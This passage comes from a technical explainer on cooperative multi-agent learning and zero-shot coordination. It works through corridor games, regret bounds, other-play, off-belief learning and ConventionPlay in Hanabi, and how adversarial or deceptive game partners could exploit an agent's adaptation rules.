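No amount of training lets an agent do well with every partner if two reasonable partners require opposite behaviour. Wang and colleagues give a one-step example in which two agents simultaneously pick up one of two objects each and succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. If success is worth 1 and the agent takes the first object with probability $p$, its regret is $p$ with the first partner and $1-p$ with the second. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

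Screening out saboteurs doesn't help, because both partners are competent and either would succeed every time with a suitable teammate. Wang and colleagues accept that zero regret may be impossible and aim to minimize worst-case regret instead. In this example, the minimum is one half.

### Ten rounds in the corridor

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can learn from the early rounds. Suppose two agents pass each other in the corridor ten times, scoring 1 each time they choose the same side. The table gives the expected scores of four agents when paired with partners that keep to one side and with partners that switch sides every round.

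| Agent | Always left | Always right | Alternates, starting left | Alternates, starting right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opens left, then copies the partner's last move | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays after a match, tosses a coin otherwise | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

As in the five-round game, the copying agent scores well with a partner that keeps to one side (at least 9) and badly with one that alternates (at most 1). The alternating partner satisfies Lauffer and colleagues' rationality constraint because it would score 10 with an agent that alternates in the same rhythm. An adversary can therefore exploit a rule for adapting to partners, just as it can exploit a fixed habit.

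Coordination can also fail when neither partner is hostile. If two copying agents start on opposite sides, each keeps moving to the side the other has just left, and they score 0 over all ten rounds. People who meet in a corridor and both step aside have the same problem.

A cleverer rule can't escape the trade-off. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences of left and right. If a partner follows one of them chosen at random, its next move is a coin toss whatever has happened so far, so every agent expects

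$$10\times\tfrac12=5 .$$

An agent that scores more than 5 with some of these sequences must therefore score less than 5 with others. If an agent's expected score is at least 5 with every sequence, it is exactly 5 with every sequence, including the one in which the partner always keeps left. For each sequence, some agent would score 10, so every agent has a regret of at least 5 with at least one sequence.

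Partial robustness requires a much smaller sacrifice. With partners that keep to one side, the last agent in the table scores about half a point less on average than the copying agent, but its worst expected score against any partner is 3.4 rather than 0. Its expected score with a copy of itself is about 9, because a coin toss soon breaks the deadlock. This trade-off is worthwhile if most partners are steady, which is not assumed when counting all 1,024 sequences as equally likely. The retrained runner in You Shall Not Pass similarly became harder to confuse but lost slightly more often to its ordinary opponent.

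### Partners that are learning too

More time doesn't solve the problem if the partner is also adapting. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study games that repeat forever. They set the agent a modest target, which is to match the long-run average of the best single action it could have repeated from the start. With $V$ for the long-run average, $E$ for the set of such fixed strategies, $\pi$ for the agent and $\phi$ for the partner, the shortfall is

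$$\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi).$$

Their first example uses partners that never forgive. The agent chooses a row, and the partner chooses a column.

| | First | Second | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One partner plays "first" until the agent plays "second", then plays "safe" forever. Another plays "second" until the agent plays "first", then also plays "safe" forever. The agent's opening move therefore keeps one partner cooperating but makes the other switch permanently to "safe". The agent's best option is to choose between "first" and "second" by a coin toss and stick to the result, which gives an average payoff of 1.5 with each partner, although 2 was possible with either. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that falling back on a safe action after a surprise is reasonable behaviour, so this kind of partner is more plausible than one that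 ruins the task.

They then exclude such grudges. They require that if the agent commits to an action for good, its long-run average approaches the same value whatever happened earlier. A guarantee is still impossible. In a game where two players score 1 by choosing the same one of $N$ options, with $N$ at least 3, every learning rule has some partner of this forgiving kind that leaves it with a shortfall of at least

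$$\frac12\Big(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\Big)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The bound is close to 0.06 for three options and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches one half as the number of options grows.

The partner in the proof keeps increasing how long the agent must stick with an action before the partner settles down, so every trial is too short to show what the action would eventually earn. Ordinary learners can behave like this too. In fictitious play, an old and simple learning rule, a player chooses the best response to how often the other player has taken each action so far. If an agent has kept left for 100 rounds, it has to keep right for more than 100 before such a partner switches to the right.

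Algorithms with guarantees exist for partners that always settle within a fixed time. The theorem also doesn't apply to a corridor with only two sides. It shows that a bad partner exists for each learner, but not that any learner would meet one. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest looking for guarantees that hold when the partner adapts only in ways that serve the shared goal.

### Ignoring labels

If an agent can't prepare for every convention, it might at least avoid arbitrary ones of its own. Other-play does this by training an agent with a relabelled copy of its partner. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the agent maximises

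$$\mathbb E_{\phi\in\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

The formula shows why other-play can't help in the one-round corridor, where the only relabelling besides leaving everything alone is to swap left and right. The average is then

$$\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]+\tfrac12\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big]=\tfrac12$$

for all values of $p$ and $q$, so training has nothing to improve.

The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player during training. They added this shuffling to SAD, a strong self-play method, and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict which cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another.

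| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores greatly and lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points, so the conventions it discarded had added almost nothing even for agents that shared them. The trade-off is much worse in the lever game, where other-play lowers the self-play reward by a tenth.

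The other-play agent also did better than the self-play agent with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before the last life was lost, so they are not comparable with the usual Hanabi scores.

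Some arbitrary conventions survive shuffling the colours because they don't depend on particular colours. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Differences in such conventions were more common in larger networks, while the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly.

The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues note that finding these is computationally hard, and they instead train a hierarchy of agents, with all the levels learning at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns transformations that roughly preserve the expected score, including some that aren't simple relabellings. Agents trained with 11 of these in Hanabi averaged 23.59 when the training procedure transformed their partners.

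### Taking a partner's moves literally

Off-belief learning, on which ADVERSITY builds, deals with conventions that relabelling misses. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to assume that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ made all past moves and that its own policy $\pi_1$ will make all future ones. If $o$ is what a player has seen and $h$ is a full history that fits it, the agent values its position as

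$$\sum_h P(h\mid o,\pi_0)\,V_{\pi_1}(h),$$

where $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the return expected if both players follow $\pi_1$ from then on. With a random $\pi_0$, only the literal content of past moves counts.

A small game shows how much reward agents give up to be robust. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn the team 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns the team 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. Separately trained agents earn 10 if their codes agree and lose 10 if they don't, for an average of about 0.

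Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would switch it on equally often for cats and dogs. Guessing is then worth 0, so he declines and the team gets 0.5. Alice does better by removing the barrier, which earns $10-5=5$. Every separately trained pair does the same. This is half the team's self-play reward, but the team no longer depends on a shared code.

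The method can be repeated, with level 1 as the assumed past policy for level 2, and so on. Each level then infers a little more from a partner's moves. The table gives the Hanabi scores, including scores with three bots that the agents had not met in training. The other-play agents have an advantage with Rank Bot, which is one of the five other-play agents.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
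|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Playing without conventions lowers the self-play score by about 3 points, and level 4 recovers almost all of that loss. But level 2 has the highest minimum score across the three bots. The later levels score higher with Color Bot and lower with Rank Bot, which suggests that they have moved towards conventions based on colour.

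Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure this return to conventions directly in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. For every card an agent plays, they calculate the chance that it will fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and then compare the average prediction with the actual failure rate. Level-1 agents fail 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, and level-5 agents fail 21.68 points less often. The gap is 26.16 points for people of all skill levels on an online platform whose community teaches a system of conventions. Some of the gap may come from partners giving hints about playable cards, but its steady growth from level to level is consistent with agents reading more into each hint.

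High cross-play scores at the upper levels therefore reflect shared conventions more than a lack of conventions. Separately trained agents reach nearly the same conventions because each level follows from the one below. This works only in games where players take turns. In the one-round corridor, off-belief learning is identical to self-play, and different runs may settle on different sides. If the designers treated the choices as two hidden turns and agreed on a starting policy that chooses left more often, all their agents would keep left, but the agreement would be a convention too.

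### Would these agents withstand an adversary?

The main experiments on other-play and off-belief learning don't include a trained adversary. Hu and colleagues prove that if every designer uses other-play, none can do better by switching methods, but this doesn't cover an attacker, who isn't trying to coordinate.

The ADVERSITY policies provide the closest test. They scored 9.07 with the off-belief bot they were trained to differ from, while off-belief agents score about 21 to 24 with one another. They scored only 1.94 with Rank Bot, so if that bot is the other-play agent of the same name, its convention is easy to break. These policies were not full attackers, because the last levels of their training no longer rewarded incompatibility.

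Hints in Hanabi can't be false, so a partner can't deceive a level-1 agent, which takes them literally. But the agent expects its partner to respond to the agent's hints as another level-1 agent would, and a partner with a different convention may misread them. A partner can presumably deceive higher-level agents as well as misread their hints. At level 5, about 40% of the cards that agents play have just received a colour hint, and these plays fail 40 percentage points less often than one would expect from the literal information. A partner that used colour hints only to describe cards could lead a level-5 agent to play many cards that don't fit.

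Another result from Fukushima and Puphal suggests that such an attack would need to disrupt several situations at once. They stopped agents from playing cards in situations where conventions mattered most. Blocking plays in one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally common plays at random, partly because the agents made the plays later in other situations. Blocking plays in several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the sum of the separate losses.

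### Leading as well as following

An agent trained with partners that never change their convention learns to follow, even if the partner could have switched to something better. Sriraman and colleagues' method, ConventionPlay, trains an agent to find out what its partner can do. The first stage trains many agents by self-play and groups them into conventions by how well they score together. The second trains followers, each of which learns to work with some of the conventions but never all. The final agent trains with both kinds of partner, so it has to discover whether to lead or follow.

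The grouping also gives the agent more practice with rare conventions. Self-play finds some conventions much more often than others, so partners chosen at random from the population seldom use the rare ones. In a test with four equally valuable conventions, choosing a convention first and then a partner that uses it raised the return by up to 40%.

A version of the ten-round corridor shows when probing pays. Suppose matching on the left scores 1, matching on the right scores 2, and the partner starts on the left. An agent that always keeps left scores 10. An agent that probes keeps right for two rounds, continues if the partner has joined it by the second, and otherwise returns to the left. It scores 18 with a partner that follows after one round and 8 with a partner that never moves. If a fraction $f$ of partners can follow, probing is worthwhile when

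$$18f+8(1-f)>10,\qquad\text{that is, when } f>0.2 .$$

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In a 20-round matching game, the agents choose among eight actions. In a rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks, and in Task-Relay they use tools to build an object in one of five ways. The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value. For each partner, it shows the average share of the best possible return that ConventionPlay reached, alongside the highest share reached by any of seven rival agents.

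| Game | Partners | ConventionPlay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 86% | 95% |
| Matching | Trained followers | 81% | 64% |
| Matching | Scripted followers | 51% | 49% |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 97% | 88% |
| Rendezvous | Trained followers | 91% | 75% |
| Rendezvous | Scripted followers | 78% | 63% |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 63% | 61% |
| Task-Relay | Trained followers | 67% | 18% |
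| Task-Relay | Scripted followers | 68% | 29% |

(These figures are for the version that groups agents by spectral clustering, which did better than the alternative in most of these tests.)

ConventionPlay's largest gains are in Task-Relay, where rival agents and their partners often waited for each other to commit. Its main loss is with fixed partners in the matching game, where it loses 9 percentage points by the table's measure. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0–5% of reward. The figures differ because the table counts every partner equally, and probing wastes the most time with partners fixed on low-value conventions. With a partner fixed on the least valuable action, ConventionPlay probed for three to six rounds, while most rivals matched the partner within one to three.

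Two agents that both probe can also interfere with each other. In a smaller version of the study for a workshop in May 2026, Sriraman and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself. In a matching game whose conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay reached 60% of the best possible return, while the k-level method reached 92%. ConventionPlay did slightly better than its rivals in the corresponding rendezvous game, so the problem doesn't arise in every game.

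### A partner that misleads the probe

Sriraman and colleagues did not train any partner to mislead their agent. The scripted partners in their matching game don't mislead it either. They start with one action, switch if the agent tries another that they know, and then keep to it. The corridor with unequal sides suggests two ways a deceptive partner could exploit the probe.

The partner could pretend to be flexible. Suppose it keeps right in the second round only and left in all the others. The probing agent takes the move as a sign that its partner has followed, stays on the right, and scores 2. An agent that never probed would score 9. The partner still passes the competence test, because a teammate that knew its sequence would score 11, and it meets the rationality constraint, because its play is a best response to an agent that follows the same sequence. A trained agent with memory would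 probably notice the reversal and return to the left, but the partner could then repeat the trick.

A partner that can follow could also pretend to be rigid by keeping left throughout the probe, which holds the agent to 8 points instead of 18. During those two rounds, no agent could distinguish it from a partner that can't change. Longer probes don't solve this. If the partner follows only after seeing the agent keep right for five rounds, a patient agent scores nothing in the first half and 10 in the second, which is no better than keeping left from the start. With a partner that never moves, the same five-round probe would halve the agent's score.
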